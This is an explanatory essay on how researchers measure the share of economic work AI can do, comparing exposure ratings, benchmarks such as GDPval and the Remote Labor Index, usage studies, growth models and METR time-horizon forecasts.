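The halving rule is also a choice. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) wanted to include tasks that are only partly text, so they asked GPT-4 which tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%. It picked 11,768 of O*NET's 18,786 tasks, or 62.6%.

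The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied Eloundou's ratings to American employment in 2025. About 1% of jobs were fully exposed, but more than a quarter of employment was in jobs that were 90 to 99% exposed. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 90% raises the share of jobs that count as exposed by a factor of more than 25. A person may still do up to half the original work on an exposed task, so someone in a job that is 95% exposed could still work up to 52.5% of the original hours (47.5% on exposed tasks and 5% on the rest).

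Ratings made from descriptions take little effort to produce, and they are the only method here that covers the whole economy, but they can be wrong about what AI turns out to be good at. *Working with AI*, the Microsoft study of chatbot conversations, compared its scores with Eloundou's and found a correlation of 0.73 across occupations, weighted by employment, which is decent for predictions made from descriptions. The study also suggests that the ratings underestimated AI's relevance to some office jobs, including proofreading and software development.

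### Grading samples of work

Mertens and colleagues then tested AI on the tasks GPT-4 had picked. GPT-5 turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words containing everything needed to do the work. Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated five answers to the same scenario, without being told that AI had written them.

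The ratings ran from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer unedited as "minimally sufficient", an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was above average. The researchers used 7 as their main pass mark.

They published their first results in March 2026, based on more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate of the leading models rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. In a later version, with 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

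These numbers depend heavily on the pass mark. For a one-hour task, the curves fitted to the March data put the average success rate across all the models at about 63% with a pass mark of 7, 52% with 8 and 28% with 9. The leading models were improving by 8 to 11 percentage points a year, so raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 cancels roughly a year of progress.

The study covered only work that can be done as text. Answers passed 69% of the time for installation, maintenance and repair jobs and 68% for construction, but only 56% for computing and mathematical jobs and 50% for legal ones. The construction figure covers a builder's written work and no bricklaying, so it doesn't show that AI is better at building houses than at writing software.

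Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. In the later version, if AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, it succeeds at about 53% of tasks that take ten times as long. METR's researchers found a much steeper decline for software and research tasks, which would lower the rate to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the difference may be that the software tasks have more definite right answers, and they calculate that errors in workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain it.

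The researchers' scenarios are also tidier than real work. The models never had to open a file, find a missing number or ask a colleague what the client meant. The researchers removed scenarios that workers called unrealistic, but a realistic scenario can still leave out the part of the job that takes the most effort.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has a higher pass mark, because AI's work must be at least as good as an expert's. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total pay. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

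GDPval counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o labeled at least 60% of its tasks digital, with tasks weighted by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40% of a "digital" job can therefore be work that GDPval doesn't test. Multiplying a GDPval score by the $3 trillion paid to workers in these occupations wouldn't show how much pay AI could replace.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, for which other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI work, spending over an hour on each comparison. These experts may sometimes have guessed which work was the AI's, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally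 referred to itself as Grok.

The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Both figures compare AI's work with experts' work, so neither is the share of tasks that AI can do. If two equally good experts competed and there were no ties, each would win about half the time, so a score near 50% means that AI is roughly level with the experts. Some of the work that lost may still have been usable. GPT-5, for example, lost mainly because of formatting. When the researchers added instructions telling it to check its files and look at the finished pages, its win rate rose by five percentage points, though the model hadn't changed.

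Two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, so a verdict of "as good as an expert" depends partly on the grader's taste.

In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval and two similar tests. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't expect high scores to show that AI could take over a digital profession. Patwardhan and colleagues, who created GDPval, acknowledge that it gives AI the full context at the start and leaves out work that depends on talking to other people.

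### Paying for a whole project

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's instructions, the input files and the finished work. The 240 projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. All but ten are private so that developers can't train on them.

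The projects cover only some kinds of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that needed physical labor or contact with other people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming because graders couldn't easily check it in a web browser. Excluding it probably lowers the scores, since programming is one of AI's strengths.

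The Remote Labor Index counts a project as automated if human graders decide that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Work that is mostly right gets no credit. When the index was released in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure was weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every project failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always because both failed the project. At a pass rate of 41%, random graders would agree only about half the time, so a high agreement rate would now be much stronger evidence.

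Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in November.

| When | Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best system at release | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
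| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise by July came from a better setup for the AI. The Center for AI Safety gave the models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the project's budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. These changes are reasonable, since a human freelancer also has a computer and can revise a draft. But the jump from 4.2% to 15.8% reflects both a better model and a better setup, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

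The choice of grader could have changed the score even more. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as people did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how that can happen. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures, which a grader would have noticed only by opening the model file.

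As in the study by Mertens and colleagues, the time a project took people was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI, which did no worse on projects that took longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. An AI that could complete only the projects priced at or below the $200 median would automate about half of all projects, but those projects would be worth at most about a sixth of the roughly $144,000 total.

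Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of buying the whole set of projects. If a freelancer charges $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and AI can do just one of them for $50, the automation rate is one in three whichever project it is. But autoflation is 65% if AI can do the $700 project, because the total falls from $1,000 to $350, and only 5% if it can do the $100 project, because the total falls to $950.

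Epoch AI tried something closer to employment by testing AI on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the grading rubric. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

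These results are compatible. An assistant who gets two thirds of every assignment right is useful, but someone else has to find and fix the remaining third. At Epoch AI, the best models may already have crossed the threshold of "does most of the work", but none has crossed that of "could hold the job".

### Looking at what people use AI for

Researchers can also study how people use AI instead of giving it artificial tests. *Working with AI* covers 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model sorted the conversations into 332 work activities from O*NET, once by what the user wanted and again by what the AI did. If someone asks how to repair a machine, for example, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is explaining. In 40% of conversations the two lists of activities had nothing in common, which shows that helping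 with an activity is different from performing it.

An occupation's score is a sum over its activities. Each activity adds

*completion rate × scope share × weight*

if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and nothing otherwise. The completion rate is how often the AI seems to have finished what the user asked for. The scope share is how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the weight reflects the activity's importance in the job. An activity with a completion rate of 80%, a scope share of 50% and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.08 to the score. If its share of use slips from 0.05% to 0.04%, it adds zero, although the AI is no worse at it.

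The cutoff is about 50 conversations in the main sample of about 100,000. The researchers chose it because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered, which makes occupations easier to compare. That is a sensible reason, but they did not base the cutoff on how much use would prove that AI can do an activity, so the study's totals are much less reliable than its ranking of occupations.

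The scores based on Copilot use correlated only weakly with wages (0.13). Most exposure ratings correlate more strongly, so weighting by the wage bill instead of headcount should change a total based on Copilot use less than it would change most others.

Usage can understate what AI can do, because a lawyer, for example, may not be allowed to paste a client's documents into a free chatbot. It can also overstate AI's ability, because people try things that don't work. Copilot did relatively badly at data analysis and image generation, even where these uses were common enough to pass the cutoff.

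A survey of workers by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities found that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. Workers estimated that this saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. People are still working while they use AI, so neither figure is the share of work that AI has taken over.

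### Why the headline shares differ

Two other widely quoted estimates try to cover the whole American economy. In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57% of US working hours. AI agents accounted for about 44 percentage points of that and robots for 13. The Iceberg Index, from researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, matches thousands of AI tools to the skills each occupation uses. It found that AI could perform skills worth 11.7% of wages.

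| Measure | Share | Scope | Unit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | About 1% | All US jobs | Jobs | Every task exposed |
| Penn Wharton | Over 25% | All US jobs | Employment | 90 to 99% of the job exposed |
| McKinsey | 57% | All US work, including physical work | Hours | Existing technology could do it in theory |
| Iceberg Index | 11.7% | Skills used in US occupations | Wages | Existing AI tools can perform the skill |
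| Mertens and colleagues | Just over 70% (leading models, 2025) | Text tasks of about 1.5 hours | Graded answers | A manager would accept it unedited |
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | Digital tasks in 44 occupations | Comparisons | At least as good as an expert's work |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) | Selected freelance projects | Projects | A client would accept it, and it's as good as the freelancer's |
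| Copilot study | Almost 0% to almost 100% | All US occupations | Workers | Half of tasks covered, at different usage cutoffs |
| St. Louis Fed survey | 5.7% (2025) | All US work | Hours | The worker was using generative AI |

McKinsey's 57% and the Iceberg Index's 11.7% look hardest to reconcile, since both describe what existing technology could do across the economy. McKinsey includes robots, but removing them only lowers its figure to 44%. The Iceberg Index weights by wages instead of hours, but that doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because AI exposure tends to rise with pay and wage weights should push the index up. The remaining difference is the rule for deciding that AI can do something. McKinsey counts activities that technology could in theory perform, while the Iceberg Index counts skills that tools already perform, a narrower test that gives a smaller figure.

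The other figures can all be true of a single workplace. For example, an office might do 100 hours of work a week. Raters judge that AI could speed up 60 of those hours, so exposure is 60%. When the staff give AI single tasks, it does 70% of them acceptably. But the office sells projects of five such tasks each, and a client rejects a project if any task is wrong. If the errors are independent, the AI completes 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, of projects. The staff so far use AI for only six hours a week, so usage is 6%.

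Suppose a new model does 85% of single tasks acceptably. Its success rate on projects is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44%. The task measure has risen by 15 percentage points, and the project measure has more than doubled. The same improvement would look like steady progress on the task measure and a sudden leap on the project measure.

This may partly explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose so fast after July 2026, but the arithmetic is too simple. If errors simply accumulated from step to step, long projects should fail more often than short ones, and they don't. An AI that checks its own work can also fix an early mistake before the client sees it.

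### Which measures can show a trend

A measure can show whether AI is improving only if the tasks, pass mark and testing conditions stay the same, and few of the measures researchers use keep all three fixed.

Ratings made from task descriptions are poor at tracking AI progress. Anyone who reuses Eloundou's 2023 ratings will get the same exposure for each task however good AI becomes, so the total can change only when people change jobs. New raters could rate the tasks again, but they would bring a new idea of what software might be built on a language model. McKinsey updates its view of the technology, but its estimates don't show a clear trend either. In 2023 it said that existing technology could automate activities taking up 60 to 70% of employees' time, but its 2025 figure for the United States was 57%. The two estimates covered different places and used different methods, so the lower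 figure doesn't mean that AI got worse.

Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence of a trend. They gave every model the same instructions and default settings, and workers rated old and new models during the same period, so the workers' standards had little chance to rise as they got used to better AI. However, the study only covers models up to August 2025.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88 to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, at the minimally sufficient level. With a pass mark of 9, the range is 78 to 91%. They treat these figures as upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow. Even if the projection is correct, it would apply only to written tasks that come with all the information needed.

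GDPval can also be repeated, because OpenAI has kept the tasks and the experts' original work. But the 220 tasks used for the published scores are public, so later models may have trained on them. The researchers suggest that once AI regularly beats the experts, they could compare new models with strong older models instead. That would keep the test useful for ranking models, but a 50% score would no longer mean AI was level with a human expert.

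The Remote Labor Index is the best of these tests for tracking AI performance on whole projects over time, because it has private projects, fixed human work for comparison and a demanding pass mark. Its main weakness is that the setup changes. Each time the setup improves, the testers should run at least one older model in it, which is simple but expensive. For example, if Opus 4.6 scored 8% with the July tools instead of 4.2%, the tools would account for about a third of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%.

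Hinchcliffe notes that the best score on the index has doubled about every three months and warns against projecting that pace to 2030. The pace can't last even until next summer, because a second doubling from 41.3% would exceed 100%.

Every round of the St. Louis Fed survey includes a question about hours of use, so its results can show a trend in use. Copilot data could also show one if the cutoff were fixed. Between the first and last months of the study, the number of activities that made up 75% of users' goals grew from 20 to 28, which raised the scores of many occupations. That increase might equally mean that the AI had improved or that people had thought of more things to ask it.

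## How automation changes which work is valuable

Nobody can keep the economy's tasks the same from year to year the way researchers can with a test. When machines take over some work, that work usually gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and its share of total spending changes. The people who used to do it move to other work, some of it new. "Most economically valuable work" can therefore mean different tasks from one decade to the next, even if the definition stays the same.

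### Farming and textiles

An automated industry's share of the economy can rise or fall, as Epoch AI shows with two industries. Farming made up most of GDP in many preindustrial societies. Machines made it far more productive, but people can only eat so much, and farming is now 1 to 2% of the US economy. During the Industrial Revolution, powered looms and spinning machines also made British textile workers far more productive, but that industry grew into a key part of the economy.

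When one kind of work or product gets cheaper, the change in its share of spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily it can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more of it, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share falls. If the elasticity is above 1, they buy so much more that its share rises. At exactly 1, its share stays the same.

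Computers have behaved more like farming so far. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. That share is now smaller than it was in 2000, even though a chip holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

Machines' total share of spending need not shrink, even if each automated task loses value, because machines also keep taking over new tasks. This spread counters the Baumol effect, in which work that doesn't get cheaper takes up a growing share of total spending. In the theoretical model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

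### One AI, several shares

Suppose people spend $60 on desk work and $40 on manual work, and AI then takes over all the desk work. With base-year weights, which fix each task's value at its level in one past year, AI does 60% of the work.

Suppose the price of desk work falls by 90%, while the price and quantity of manual work stay the same. If people buy twice as much desk work as before, they spend $60 × 0.1 × 2 = $12 on it. Total spending is $52, and AI's share is 23%. If they buy twenty times as much, they spend $120 out of $160, and AI's share is 75%.

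| How the work is valued | Desk work doubles | Desk work grows twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year prices and quantities | 60% | 60% |
| Base-year prices, current quantities | 75% | 97% |
| Current prices and quantities | 23% | 75% |

The AI has the same abilities in every cell. Measured by current spending, it does "most" of the work only if the quantity of desk work grows at least 6.7-fold, which brings spending on desk work to $40. With less growth, the AI no longer meets the definition because it has made desk work so cheap. The middle row shows that holding prices fixed isn't enough on its own, since AI's share still rises whenever people buy more of what it produces.

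The relative price falls tenfold in both cases, so the elasticity is log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.3, when the quantity doubles, and log 20 ÷ log 10, or about 1.3, when it grows twentyfold.

The share of work AI can do is different again when measured by wages. Once employers no longer pay anyone for desk work, all wages go to manual workers, and AI can do 0% of the work people are still paid to do.

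### New tasks

The AI researcher Julian Togelius thinks the economic definition of AGI is useless because automation changes which work is valuable. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), he argues that work machines take over will "simply cease to be so economically valuable", and that people will mostly stop doing it and find something else. Nobody living a thousand years ago could have imagined a financial controller or a rheumatologist. He finds it "preposterous" that any technology could be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it.

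Textiles are a counterexample to the claim that automated work loses its value. The claim that people invent new work as machines take over old work describes the past well, but past machines, such as the loom, each had a narrow range of uses. An AI that learned unfamiliar work as fast as people do could take up new jobs as soon as people invented them, and Togelius gives no reason why people would stay ahead of it.

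His argument about dates is stronger. He points out that a language model sent to the distant past would have little economic use because it couldn't sow fields or milk cows. The same AI could therefore do most of the valuable work in one century and very little in another. That is a good reason to include a year in the definition of AGI, but not to give up on defining it.

Economists have tried to measure how much new work makes up for automation. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) treat automation and new tasks as opposing forces. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which always lowers labor's share of income and can lower the wages of the workers it displaces. New tasks come from reorganizing production or dividing it more finely, and they tend to raise both wages and labor's share. For example, software took over many office tasks, but people also found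 new work in programming and connecting computer systems.

Researchers compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by traits such as education and age, between 1980 and 2016. In groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation, wages fell 12% relative to other groups, and people worked 8.2% fewer hours each. In groups that gained 10% more tasks, relative wages rose 8.5% and hours rose 26%. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84% of the change in wage differences between the groups.

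These results support Togelius's view that new tasks matter a great deal, but not his confidence that they will always appear. The comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether new tasks made up for automation across the whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe new tasks as ones that people perform, which is partly a historical finding and partly an assumption that AI won't perform them instead.

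It isn't always clear what counts as a new task. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat most inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. A list of tasks this broad might last for centuries, while O*NET's far more detailed list goes out of date faster.

AI can also change where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides a data scientist's job into five steps: defining the question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting it. If AI does the middle three in one go and the data scientist checks only the report, those three steps become a single task. AI then works on three of the five original steps (60%) but only one of the three resulting tasks (33%).

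Combining steps can also change who does them. Even if a data scientist is slightly better than AI at finding data, a firm may give that step to AI because doing it by hand would interrupt the sequence. Demirer and colleagues found that AI use in American occupations clusters in neighboring steps, although they used a language model to order the steps. Whether AI takes over a task can therefore depend on the tasks around it, which a list of separate tasks doesn't record.

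### Davidson's 2020 basket

One way to stop the value of work from moving is to fix it at a past date. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the rule:

*weight of a task = pay that people earned while doing it ÷ all the pay that people earned*

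Each person's pay for a task is their hourly pay multiplied by the hours they spent on it.

Davidson forecasts the time between AI that could "readily automate" 20% of these tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for everyone it would replace. Neither milestone requires anyone to deploy the AI.

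He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World GDP was about $100 trillion when he wrote, and about half of it went to workers, so 20% of their work was worth roughly $10 trillion a year. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years. It took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

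Davidson expects the Baumol effect to reduce the automated tasks' share of GDP, but this wouldn't lower AI's score because the weights are fixed at their 2020 values. In the desk-work example, a measure with fixed weights would stay at 60% however prices changed.

Forecasters can easily bring current prices back in by accident, though. Davidson inferred that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023, because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and 1% of the tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year. But AI's revenue depends on what companies charge for it now. In the desk-work example, AI earns $12 for twice the work that used to cost $60, so judging its share by revenue would greatly underestimate it. Davidson acknowledges that AI's effect on GDP may be greater than its market size. His conclusion was probably right for 2023, but the method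 becomes less reliable as AI gets cheaper.

The main drawback of a fixed basket is that it becomes outdated. Davidson concedes in the notes to the version published by Open Philanthropy that the set of tasks isn't literally fixed, because people introduce new ones over time. Suppose that by 2035 a quarter of spending on cognitive work goes to tasks that didn't exist in 2020. An AI that could do all the old tasks and none of the new ones would score 100% with 2020 weights but 75% with 2035 weights. The median date for the 100% milestone in Davidson's simulations was 2043, when the basket would be 23 years old.

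An old basket is still better for comparing forecasts than one that changes unnoticed, because two forecasts that use the old basket at least refer to the same work. Forecasters can also move to a newer base year, as statistical agencies do for consumer prices, and publish AI's score on both baskets. Readers could then see how much of a change in the score came from the new basket and how much from better AI.

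### From automated work to economic growth

Some thresholds, including the broad version of transformative AI, depend on what AI does to the economy and not on a list of tasks. To forecast when AI will cross one, people need to know how much output grows when AI takes over part of the work. A common tool for this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI uses one with two kinds of work:

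*Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work, and *A* is the general level of technology. *α* is the weight given to remote work. *ρ* determines the elasticity σ through the formula σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1, and an elasticity of 10 to a ρ of 0.9.

Epoch AI estimates that 34% of work is remote, then multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, as if data centers were running tens of billions of digital workers. It assumes that about half of the displaced people move to in-person work. GDP at least doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. If these changes took a decade, the economy would grow over 7% a year in the first case and over 25% in the second.

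With the low elasticity, the economy runs short of in-person work, so extra remote work soon adds very little. With the high elasticity, people replace in-person services with remote ones, as patients did when they saw doctors by video during the pandemic.

Under the same function, a share based on current value can be very unstable. If remote work starts at 34% of total value and its output grows a hundredfold while nobody changes jobs, its share falls to about 0.5% with an elasticity of 0.5 but rises to about 97% with an elasticity of 10. An AI that did all remote work could therefore be doing almost none of the economically valuable work or almost all of it, depending on the elasticity.

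### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of function, but apply it to many tasks and set the elasticity at 0.3. At that value every task is a "weak link", because a shortage of any one limits total output, however abundant the others are. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

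Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

*(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Jones and Tonetti assume cognitive work is a third of GDP and get a gain of 18% (the formula gives 19%). In the January 2026 version of their paper, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and got 50%. Lowering the elasticity in March cut the estimated gain by nearly two thirds.

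Their calculation assumes that displaced workers do no other work, whereas Epoch AI assumes that half of them move into other work. The table below shows how this difference affects growth in output when AI becomes infinitely productive at a third of all work, in a simple economy where labor is the only input.

| Elasticity | Displaced workers stay idle | Half move to other work | All move to other work |
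|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 49% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 125% |
| 0.67 | 125% | 181% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti's calculation is in the top-left cell, and Epoch AI's cautious case is close to the middle cell. The bottom-right cell matches a simplified example that Davidson gave before adding a limit for scarce equipment. That example used an elasticity of about 0.67 and assumed that everyone moved to the remaining work. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI therefore comes from different assumptions about the elasticity and about what people do after losing their jobs.

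Displaced workers do move in Jones and Tonetti's full model, which follows the economy year by year. In that model, automation also helps people produce new ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. The results depend on how fast machines improve.

The slower scenario continues the historical pattern in American business, where machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. In the faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income here means only that nothing in the model limits growth any longer.

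### What divides the forecasts

The evidence for both high and low values of the elasticity is weak. Epoch AI points to the pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers went remote and GDP fell by only about 9%. It fitted its model to American data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, which it says to take "with a huge grain of salt". It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how well skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested a value closer to 4. As a pessimistic lower bound, it uses 0.5, a common figure for food and other goods.

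The pandemic is a poor guide to this question because it showed only that many people could do their usual tasks from home, not that remote work could replace the work of the nurses and shelf stackers who kept going in. Epoch AI acknowledges that the remote share of work may be larger than it looks, but argues that automation would then have a huge effect. The size of that effect also depends on the elasticity. If 60% of work were remote and the elasticity were 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of 48%, which is large but far from tenfold.

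Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how well machines and workers replace each other, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that, because firms can also respond by changing which tasks they automate. This evidence is more directly relevant, and it puts the elasticity at or below what Epoch AI considers the pessimistic limit. But it comes from an economy in which machines couldn't do most cognitive work, and nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in such work. People may also find more substitutes when they have decades to change what they buy and how they organize production. A low elasticity therefore seems a more reliable assumption for the first few years of automation than for the long run.

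The forecasts also differ on timing. Epoch AI assumes that AI has already automated remote work and calculates what follows, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation will spread. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation is fragile because they got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the true rate was half their estimate, the gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

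Recent progress, such as the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores, makes their slower scenario hard to accept for remote work. But those scores are weak evidence about in-person work, where many of the weak links are.

The last disagreement is about whether some work will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy and AI became infinitely productive at the other 95%, output would grow about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. AI's share of the work would be 95% measured by base-year weights but close to zero measured by current spending, because almost all income would go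 to the carers, electricians and teachers.

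## How a changed threshold shifts a forecast date

A changed threshold can move a forecast date by a few months or by decades. If the old and new thresholds are on the same numerical scale, forecasters can calculate the shift from the gap between the thresholds and how fast AI is improving. They most often use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete.

### Counting doublings

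Suppose the leading models' time horizon doubles every *d* months. If it is now *C* hours, the wait until it reaches a threshold of *A* hours is

*wait = d × log₂(A ÷ C)*

The logarithm counts doublings. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so with a doubling time of four months the wait is a year. If a forecaster replaces threshold *A* with threshold *B*, the date moves by

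*shift = d × log₂(B ÷ A)*

The current horizon, *C*, cancels out, so two people who disagree about how good AI is today can still agree on how much the new threshold changes the date.

Full-time work comes to about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 hours a year. If a forecaster first requires AI to complete a month-long task and later a year-long one, the threshold rises twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. That adds about 14 months to the forecast if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, and 25 months if it doubles every seven. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months as the trend since 2019 and four as a possible faster pace in 2024.

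### Where the numbers come from

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each of its tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

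*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task of length *t*, *α* reflects how capable the AI is, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

The doubling time depends on the year from which the trend is measured. Using its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, moving the threshold from a month-long task to a year-long one would delay the forecast date by 23, 15 or 10 months, respectively.

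Those tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach month-long tasks around April 2027 and year-long tasks around May 2028 at that pace.

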